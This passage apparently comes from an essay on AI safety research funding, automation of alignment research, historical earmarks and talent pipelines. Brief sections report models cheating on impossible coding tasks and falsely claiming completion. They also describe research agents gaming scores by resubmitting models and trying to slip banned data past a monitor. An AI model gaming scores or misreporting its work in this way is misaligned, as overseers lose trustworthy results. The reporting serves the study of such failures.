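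One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, which had attracted much less attention. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic estimated that its effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation, it was easy for anyone to use, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same by training the model on examples of good dialogue instead.

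Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that estimate. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic thought the $10 billion would do more harm than most AI investment because more of it would go directly towards general AI.

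The early evidence somewhat favoured the critic. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another person's guess. Comparing two OpenAI models looked more promising, because OpenAI had trained one with supervised examples and its successor with RLHF. Christiano saw a real but modest improvement in the successor, though OpenAI may also have changed the data or other methods.

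Later evidence partly supports both sides. Methods that learn from preferences have become ordinary tools of safety research, as Christiano hoped. In a 2026 experiment described below, AI agents looking for ways to make a model less power-seeking chose such methods 95 percent of the time. But training on human approval has not made models reliably honest. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time. Those models went through many kinds of training, so we can't tell from these figures what RLHF contributed, but they support the old worry that a model can learn to produce work that merely looks right.

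Christiano's claim that others would have invented RLHF anyway is plausible. But if they would have done so soon, early work on it did less good as well as less harm. One commenter concluded that the work was neutral, and Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters. On that view, a fair assessment would compare how many weeks the work saved capability researchers with how much of a head start it gave safety researchers. Nobody has measured either. A funder considering a similar project today should at least ask who else would do it, and when.

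Spillover also matters in Gan's model. When safety compute also advances capability, a rule chosen without knowing this does 7 to 11 percentage points worse, across the variants tested, than the best rule chosen with that knowledge. Part of the reason is that with spillover, safety work reduces capability less and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew about it could justify more safety work. Uncertainty about other aspects of how safety research works worsens the results much less.

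The dispute also affects when to spend on safety research. Christiano expected most effective safety work to come once researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous, which is a reason not to spend heavily at the start. Gan finds that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the 18 months to reverse the case for putting safety compute first. That could happen if late models show faults that early ones lack, or if AI becomes good at safety research.

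### When AI does the research

AI already speeds up some research a great deal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a recurring test in which a Claude model tries to make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The goal is fixed in advance and results can be measured immediately, which is true of a lot of capability work. This supports the view, raised earlier about scorable tasks, that developers will automate capability research first.

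Safety problems with a clear score can also suit AI agents. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The strong model performed better than the weak one when trained on correct answers, and researchers measured how much of that gap could be closed using the weak model's supervision instead. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

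*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger test, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score, which it shared with the others. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

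For all ten faults, the top method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models nearly always did better than the untreated model. The quality of the scoring mattered. When agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, their method did not generalise.

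Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, who each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because people could not improve their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents could win with a very low score. The participants also may not have been the strongest researchers.

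The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, and others tried to get banned training data past the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. That is reassuring about these agents, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

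One part of the study was closer to real model development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best result was 65 percent on an alignment test, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, so a replication by an outside team would add useful evidence.

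Together these experiments suggest that automation depends more on whether a problem has a trustworthy score than on whether it is a safety or a capability problem. AI can probably make repairing familiar faults much faster. Capability research still seems likely to gain more overall, because more of its problems have such scores. New or rare faults have no benchmark for an agent to work towards, and Chen and colleagues expect some to appear only in tasks lasting days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. They worry that alignment will keep improving, but more slowly than capability.

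If they are right, funders can get the most from cheap automated research by paying people to build better tests. An agent in the study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training, while each human researcher cost $150 an hour. At those prices, it makes little sense to pay people to compete with agents at raising a known score. People could instead look for faults that nobody has described yet and design realistic tests that a model cannot easily recognise as tests.

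## Who pays for safety research

Frontier developers pay for their own safety teams, but most other safety researchers depend on philanthropy, and most of that money comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology. In 2014 two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, did almost all the work in the field and spent $1.75 million between them, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). By 2016 more than 50 organisations had safety programmes, and total spending was about $6.6 million. The original figure for 2017 was $10.5 million, a forecast made that February which its author called "a very loose guess", though people sometimes quote $9 million.

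AI Impacts also warned that spending on safety research can rise faster than the amount of work done. Several leading researchers had recently left nonprofits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost far more to employ. These moves raised measured spending without adding any researchers to the field.

FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the Future Fund in February 2022. By August, it had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt that November and the fund closed. Some promised grants never arrived, and many recipients who were paid after mid-August had to return the money.

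The largest outside funder today is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. As recently as March, it had warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

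Coefficient's technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, less than half of the $351 million total and up from $46 million the year before. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grant proposals, lists $409 million for 2025 because it adds up two of Coefficient's public funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. All these figures are defensible, but comparing one year from one series with the next year from another gives the wrong growth rate.

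### Pledged, approved and paid

A donor may announce a sum, approve a grant months later and pay it over several years. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made some of the biggest announcements. In June 2026 it planned to invest more than $1 billion within a year. By late September it had approved over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures Manifund cites from the news site Inside Philanthropy.

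Those sums cover all the foundation's programmes, including one on curing diseases. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety, the effects of AI on young people, and defence against biological and cyber attacks. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants, so outsiders can't tell how much has reached safety researchers.

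The table gives the position at the start of November 2026. A dash marks a stage for which Manifund gives no figure.

| Source | Announced or expected | Approved or recommended | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety work in 2026 | over $1 billion | $352 million in August alone | — |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $815 million | over $750 million | nearly $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round of 2026 | $14–28 million | $63 million | — |
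| UK Alignment Project | over £27 million | — | — |
| AI Forge, second cycle | about $1.5 million per award | none yet | none yet |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant programme created around donations from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), it gave $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, whose backers include philanthropic funds as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Two US government agencies, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly run AI Forge, which supports university research on subjects such as interpretability and control. Both government programmes are small compared with Coefficient's budget. Nvidia has made a larger pledge to safety and security research in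 the UK, in the form of computing that it values at $250 million over five years.

The biggest sums are still mostly promises. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. They could not easily turn those shares into grants while the company was private. In September, Stan wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that the next $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. Safety research could not absorb nearly that much soon, since the 13 funders in Manifund's main table expect to give less than $2 billion in total in 2026.

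*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) noted in late November that Anthropic had gone public. But employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait months before they can sell their shares. They can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, take the tax deduction at once and choose a charity years later. None of the 13 funders in Manifund's table on 1 November had been set up for the Anthropic pledges. Research groups should therefore not yet hire in the expectation of receiving this money.

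### Many funds, few donors

By Manifund's rough figures, Coefficient supplied about 72 percent of the money that the main outside funders gave in 2025. If the forecasts for 2026 come true, its share will fall to about 54 percent even though its own giving more than doubles. These shares leave out government funding and AI companies' own research, and they count some money twice.

Funding for safety research depends heavily on a few individuals. A researcher who applies to SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact and Coefficient is largely asking the same two donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to SFF in 2026 and is providing $29 million of its $63 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new grant service that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. BlueDot Impact, which has made more than 1,200 small grants, received $25.6 million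 from Coefficient in 2025.

Many of the donors could also lose money at the same time. Shapira (2026) reports in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and the Anthropic pledges depend on Anthropic's share price. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading developers were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and said he would have guessed higher. Nobody offered a calculation. A fall of that size would cut safety budgets much as the collapse of FTX did, but on a far larger scale.

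One of Chen's commenters replied that money would matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. This is partly true, but a slower pace helps only if people are still working on safety, and research groups that had closed would be hard to rebuild if progress picked up again. Donors can limit the damage by selling some of their AI shares early or by funding several years of work in advance. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years.

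A dominant donor also influences what people study. In 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team published a call for proposals on a list of priority topics, and researchers who needed money had good reason to choose one of them. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, acknowledges the danger in the letter, describing a "strategic funder" trap in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. His remedy is to keep funding any proposal that looks good enough, whoever thought of it. But Coefficient is also moving towards deciding which organisations ought to exist and recruiting people to found them.

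If the main donor has a blind spot, most of the field may share it. Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, when the organisation presented itself as focused on safety. OpenAI later became a leading capability developer, and some critics now regard the grant as a serious mistake. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the money, but the case shows that donors who had thought about AI risk earlier than almost anyone could still misjudge which organisation would reduce it.

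### The disputed 2026 round

SFF's method is meant to keep any single view from dominating. Several part-time "recommenders" read the applications and estimate how much good different sums would do for each applicant. Software turns these estimates into suggested grants, and the donors decide whose suggestions to fund.

In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of the recommenders complained that the 2026 process had faulty software, five months between deadline and decision, and confusing new rules meant to limit grants for advocacy. There were about 200 proposals, up from 120 the year before, and he read none of them in full. He still thought SFF did more good than harm, and guessed that its choices delivered more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. An SFF staff member replied that shorter forms would attract careless applications, and that a faster scheme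 had already approved over $8 million in April and May.

The more serious dispute was about who could block a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 contested proposals. It first told recommenders that this panel could veto grants. Later, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), it called that a miscommunication and said the panel only advised. But the company itself can decline to process any grant whose risks it thinks outweigh the benefits. Its chief executive acknowledged that some applications recommended by evaluators had not gone through, and that the process had caused delays and a backlash.

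The company has a reasonable case, since some political campaigning about AI could do real damage and the company doesn't want to support people who promote violence. Its choice of advisers is harder to defend. It picked organisations that it had previously recommended for funding or worked with, and five of the nine have not agreed to be named. An applicant could lose a grant partly on the advice of an anonymous organisation in the same line of work, and would have no way to respond to that advice.

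Applicants also had no way to predict the budget. SFF expected to give $2 million to $4 million through its "Freedom Track", for work against concentrated power, but recommended $31 million, about eight times the top of that range. The increase helped successful applicants, but organisations can't plan their hiring around estimates that are so far off.

### Conflicts of interest

Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) points out that some of the people speeding up AI also pay for work on its dangers. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that such funding had compromised METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Bass argued that the growing value of those shares supports foundations that support METR, which evaluates Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog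 conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. METR refuses money from AI developers but accepts free use of their models.

Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Berger said they had not gone to Coefficient. These answers address the suspicion that someone is getting rich, but the foundation still has an interest in Anthropic's success. Its stake could be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, and it can give away far more if the company does well, though this is not evidence that anyone softened a test result.

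In October 2026 Coefficient announced that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they can't profit from companies affected by the AI policy work they fund. According to Manifund, the foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The rule is a real sacrifice and is easy for outsiders to understand. It affects future investments more than the older Anthropic stake, which Tuna and Moskovitz had moved into a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025.

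The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to raise $100 million in 2026, goes further and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. This protects it from the suspicion METR faced, but it also gives up what may become the largest new source of safety funding. The field is probably safer with some funders of each kind than with all of them following the same rule.

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich raises a more general objection to letting philanthropists lead. He argues that a large foundation is a form of private power that voters can't remove and that tax relief subsidises. But he thinks foundations have a proper role in trying long-term, risky ideas that companies and governments neglect. Coefficient defends its record in a similar way. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when few others would, and in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project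 that grew into MATS, now a large training programme for safety researchers. This is a good argument for how the field started, but a weaker defence of one foundation supplying most of the money once everyone agrees that the subject matters. Coefficient has begun to bring in other donors, who provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025, but Good Ventures still provided most of the rest.

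### Too few people to give the money away

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, so a budget of $1 billion comes to about $23 million each. Staff have to find out whether a team can do what it proposes, whether another donor would fund the work anyway, and whether it might speed up capability research. If they don't have time to investigate, the money goes unspent.

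Outsiders sometimes find this hard to believe because they can name established groups that could use another $10 million. Grantmakers answer that such a group may already have a large grant on the way, that it may be looking for other donors so that it doesn't depend on one, or that the money may do more good elsewhere. Starting a new organisation takes much more staff time per dollar than topping up an old one, but in Coefficient's experience it can bring greater benefits in later years.

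Applicants for small grants still struggle to get money. In July 2026 a new scheme, grantmaking.ai, gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, and reviewers screened out 143. But funders can turn down most small applications and still have millions unspent, because a $30,000 application may take nearly as long to assess as one for $3 million.

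Coefficient has responded by approving grants faster and making them larger. A typical grant now needs only one person's approval besides the main investigator's. Twelve days after the first conversation about a planned institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved $10 million for it. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

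The largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that aims for alignment methods with stronger guarantees. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution can count on $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs.

This condition addresses absorptive capacity, which is how much new money or staff a field can take in before the quality of its work falls. A new organisation can't know how many excellent researchers will join it, and if it received all the money at once, it might lower its standards to spend it. The agreement lets the organisation plan for growth and lets Coefficient hold back some of the money if too few researchers join. However, an organisation can hire quickly and still do poor research. Coefficient is also Resolution's only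 funder for now, so nobody else with money at stake is checking Coefficient's judgement.

Large, quick grants save scarce staff time and help people who need to start work soon. Small grants made through many independent decision-makers take more effort per dollar but are more likely to support an idea the main funder dislikes. A donor who wants both benefits could give part of the budget to outsiders to distribute, as Coefficient has done through BlueDot and Resolution will do with a small part of its grant.

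Pay is rising as nonprofits compete with AI companies, so the number of full-time-equivalent researchers would be a better measure than budgets of whether the new money is buying more research. If a group's budget doubles while the cost of each researcher rises by half, it can employ only a third more people. The gap between approved and paid grants is also useful to track. Some gap is normal when grants last several years, but if it keeps widening after the first year, grantees probably can't hire. It would also be a bad sign if Resolution met its hiring target mostly by taking people from other safety groups.

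### Two earlier attempts to reserve a share

Governments have sometimes funded research on a technology's risks by setting aside part of that technology's budget. This funding does not require a wealthy donor, and it grows automatically with the main programme.

The best-known example is the Human Genome Project, the effort from 1990 to 2003 to read all of human DNA. James Watson, who led the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in 1988 that 3 percent of its budget should go to research on ethical, legal and social questions. Congress raised the minimum at NIH to 5 percent in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other US agency involved, set aside about 3 percent.

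The money created a new academic field. Its scholars studied genetic privacy, consent, testing, and what might happen if insurers and employers learned people's risk of disease. In 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. The research helped make the case for that law, but patient groups and others had also campaigned for it for years, and Congress passed it five years after the project ended.

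Critics doubted that the research had much influence. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee complained in *Designing Genetic Information Policy* that the programme had no good way to turn its studies into policy, and called for an independent advisory body. Others saw the earmark as a jobs scheme for ethicists that made the project look responsible. The programme did change the sequencing work in at least one way. In 1996 the two agencies issued rules on consent and anonymity for DNA donors, and laboratories prepared new samples to comply. But the ethics programme had no power to stop or slow the sequencing, which finished two years early.

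Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, is a closer comparison because some of its safety researchers looked for physical dangers in the products. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2001 and coordinates research across many federal agencies. A 2003 law required attention to environmental and social concerns but did not earmark a fixed share of funding for them. In 2006, the agencies reported spending $37.7 million on environmental, health and safety research, about 3 percent of the initiative's total spending.

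The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, checked that figure in 2008. It found that 22 of the 119 projects, with about 18 percent of the money, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards. The agencies had no clear guidance on how to classify such work, so they may not have meant to mislead anyone. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, used a stricter definition and counted only about $13 million, or 1 percent.

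Later that year the National Research Council found that the agencies' plan lacked essential parts of a research strategy. The agencies had listed the projects they were already funding without working out what regulators most needed to know. The criticism seems to have had some effect. The government funded two university centres on the environmental effects of nanomaterials in 2008, and safety's share rose to about 5 percent over the next few years. There is little sign that the findings changed what the rest of the initiative chose to develop.

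Both cases suggest that a reserved share of the budget can create a body of researchers and protect them from cuts, but neither gives much reason to expect the main programme to wait for their results. This matters more for AI, where much of the safety research is useful only if developers change how they train or release a model. An ethicist could publish a good study of genetic discrimination without a sequencing laboratory's help, but a researcher who finds that a model deceives its testers needs the developer to act.

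The nanotechnology audit was possible because federal agencies had to give the auditors a list of projects. A legislature that wanted an earmark for AI safety could require the same of companies and have auditors read a sample of the projects, including some the company classed as ordinary product work. It could also require each company to say in advance which decisions about training or release the research was meant to inform, and to explain afterwards what it did with the results.

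## Training, pay and prestige

The money now going into AI safety will help only if there are capable people to hire. The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst had estimated 300 and 100, respectively, in 2022.

The analyst searched the web for organisations that focus on AI safety, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people at each worked on it full time. Readers soon found both overcounts and undercounts. The analyst had counted 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought it had more than 40. Another organisation was listed twice. The analyst had also counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of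 them did relevant work.

A bigger problem is that the headcount leaves out people who work on safety in ordinary university departments and includes few Chinese groups. Conference papers suggest that it misses many people. Safety papers made up 8.3 percent of those accepted in 2026 by ICLR and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. A search of 954 of these safety papers linked only 150 to a known safety organisation or funder. The search missed some links, but most of the papers probably came from people the headcount would leave out. Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for 2026.

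For capability research, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) roughly estimates that there are 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies. That would be about eight for every technical safety researcher in the world. The headcount included only 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, which would be less than 2 percent of the 5,000. The true share is probably higher, because the headcount missed some safety researchers. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

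The two groups' growth rates are harder to compare. The analyst's fitted curve shows technical safety staff growing by 21 percent a year, but the analyst assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. This counts DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company was founded, and so understates growth. One reader guessed that capability research was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, partly because OpenAI's workforce had risen from about 300 in 2021 to 3,000, but many of those employees don't do research.

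### From introductory course to job

A newcomer often starts with a university reading group or an online introductory course, then takes a practical course in machine-learning engineering or a part-time project with a mentor. The next step is usually a full-time fellowship of about three months, in which an experienced researcher supervises the newcomer's project. Graduates then look for a job, apply for a grant to work alone or return to a university.

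MATS, the largest of these fellowships, had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. According to MATS, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and a model then scored the rest. On the track for experimental research, research skills counted for half the score, technical skills for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

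One unsuccessful applicant to an earlier round reported in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) spending 22 hours applying, including 13 on applications to individual mentors and five on tests. If all 600 finalists in the summer round had spent that long, their applications would have taken more than six years of full-time work in total, and four in five finalists would have received no offer.

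MATS fellows receive money for living costs and computing, and a research manager helps keep their project on course. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 72 percent of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. Mentors who had very little time for their fellows were generally less useful. A programme that grows faster than its supply of good mentors will therefore probably get worse.

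### Who is scarce

*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for AI safety and looks to IT consulting firms as a source of engineers. That claim is hard to reconcile with the number of people applying to enter the field. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and Pivotal, a research fellowship, reports accepting around 3 percent. A spring 2026 estimate put the number of fellowship graduates that year at 2,000 to 2,500, about twice as many people as the whole field employed in the 2025 headcount.

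Low acceptance rates exaggerate the surplus, because people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship accepts 3 percent of its applicants, as many as 150 people get a place. Several fellowships also accepted fewer people than they had room for, so their staff evidently thought some rejected applicants weren't good enough.

AI safety research is mostly short of people who can supervise others. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior researchers was holding safety organisations back. Because nobody is free to train beginners, employers look for junior researchers who can already work alone. AI is making this worse by taking over some of the tasks that beginners used to learn on. If each senior researcher can supervise four juniors, organisations can take on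 four more juniors for every senior researcher they hire, but they can't take on more just because another hundred people have graduated from fellowships.

Research managers are also scarce. They plan projects with researchers, comment on drafts and notice when work has stalled. They needn't be outstanding researchers themselves. Growing organisations struggle to find heads of operations too, and there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Evidence of a shortage of founders and leaders is mostly anecdotal. There is little public information about hiring in policy, though employers seem to want people who understand both the technology and how governments work.

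Experienced people from other industries could fill some of these posts, but they find it hard to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Employers want senior people who also know the field and share its aims. Most applicants either are senior or know the field and share its aims, but not both. Most fellowships select for research skills, so good managers have few ways to learn about the field.

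A funder can pay for more junior places, which cost little per person and may reveal unusual talent that a short application would miss. But the money will probably achieve more at present if it pays senior researchers to supervise or helps experienced managers spend a few months at a safety organisation. MATS is trying both approaches. It has moved to three fellowships a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field.

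One sign of failure would be graduates moving between fellowships without finding jobs. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 LinkedIn profiles of fellows from nine programmes and found that 11 percent had done another fellowship afterwards. One reader thought this reasonable, since some people need six months to change careers and others three. The figure would be more worrying if it rose from year to year while senior posts stayed empty.

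### The pay gap

Pay differs greatly between employers, even for trainees. The table shows stipends as yearly rates so they can be compared with salaries, although no fellowship lasts a year. The Anthropic stipend comes from a third-party listing, AI Safety Tracker's *Anthropic Fellows Program May 2026*.

| Position | Yearly rate, before tax |
|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation graduate fellow, 2025 | $37,000 |
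| MATS fellow, autumn 2026 | $60,000, plus housing and meals |
| Top of the US civil service's General Schedule, 2025 | $195,200 |
| Anthropic fellow, 2026 | $200,000 |
| Researcher at Anthropic, typical advert in 2025 | over $300,000, plus shares |

A trainee at Anthropic is paid at a slightly higher rate than the most senior specialist on the US government's ordinary pay scale. Governments can make exceptions, and the UK's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000. Nonprofits can raise salaries too, but they can't offer shares, which have made many early employees of AI companies rich.

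Low pay doesn't put everyone off. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. But working unpaid for ten weeks at 24 is very different from accepting a third of one's market salary for ten years, and the survey didn't include people who never applied because they needed the money. Pay probably matters most for experienced people, who are the hardest to find, because they have the best offers elsewhere and often have families to support.

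Matching a company salary of $500,000 for ten senior researchers would cost $5 million a year, enough to pay the stipends of more than 80 MATS fellows for a year. If each senior researcher could supervise four others, hiring the ten might produce more safety research than funding the fellows, unless the ten came from other safety nonprofits.

### Does safety training supply capability teams?

Critics worry that these programmes train people for capability research, which needs many of the same skills. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 percent of the 72 respondents were working on alignment or control, and 1.4 percent, or one person, was working on capabilities. MATS later added that two more alumni had chosen the capabilities category but answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of data.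 The third described the work as helping start-ups that would improve safety.

More than half of the alumni didn't answer the survey. If one in ten of the non-respondents had gone into capability research, the true share would be about 6 percent. MATS staff have since cited longer-term records in which alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capability jobs by eight to one, which suggests a higher share in capability work than the survey did. Clay estimated that 4.5 percent of fellows across the nine programmes, or about 30 people, worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams, though some of them may do policy or security work. He also estimated that about 80 percent of alumni were still in AI safety, but he judged this quickly and without a formal definition.

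Most graduates seem to stay in safety for at least the first few years. Defenders of the programmes argue that training would be worthwhile even if far more graduates left safety. If there were 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sent 500 people to each side, the ratio of capability to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

That argument works if keeping pace means improving the ratio. It is weaker if safety research has to meet a deadline, because 500 more capability researchers could bring the deadline forward. The damage also depends on what those people would otherwise have done. A fellowship adds to capability research if a physicist discovers AI through it and then joins a pretraining team, but not if a computer scientist who already had an offer from OpenAI takes the fellowship before going there.

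Nobody has measured this. MATS could start by comparing the careers of applicants whom mentors ranked just below the cut-off with those of people just above it. Programmes should also report which team their alumni join, since "works at Anthropic" could mean safety or capability work. This matters more now that developers train safety researchers themselves. OpenAI has its own safety fellowship and will want to hire some of the people who do well in it.

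### Work that earns an academic a reputation

University researchers build their careers mainly on publications, and the most prestigious publications in AI are papers at a few huge conferences. Of the papers Silva and Oduro collected for 2020 to 2025, 76 percent came from machine-learning conferences and 2.5 percent from conferences on ethics and society. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted about three times as many papers in 2025 as the ethics and society conferences did in all six years.

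Safety research is therefore easier to publish if it looks like typical machine learning research, with a new method, a standard test and a higher score. It also helps if the experiments use a small model and take a few months. A careful check of whether an earlier result still holds, or a long study without a clear answer, is harder to publish. Of the 2,328 safety papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, 657 were about interpretability and nine were about control. Control is a newer subject and much of the work on it is published elsewhere, so academic incentives can't explain the whole difference.

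Many safety researchers choose to publish outside academic journals and conferences. In the MATS survey, 68 percent of alumni had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong. A post can reach other safety researchers the same day, but it won't count for much with a faculty hiring committee. Someone who wants to stay at a university may have to spend months turning the post into a conference paper, or choose a more conventional question from the start.

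Studying people is especially hard to fit into this system. A benchmark can measure whether a model flatters its users, but finding out whether flattery makes them worse at decisions requires studying the users. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers in every discipline wanted more research on people than they were doing.

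One interviewee lost a grant and gave up a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI because it would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. The first figure is for an unusually expensive kind of experiment and the second is one person's guess, so the true gap is probably much smaller than 300 to 1. Still, a department that counts papers gives its staff a strong reason to choose the cheaper method. One interviewee's colleague wanted to go back to benchmarks because he could finish one in a few months.

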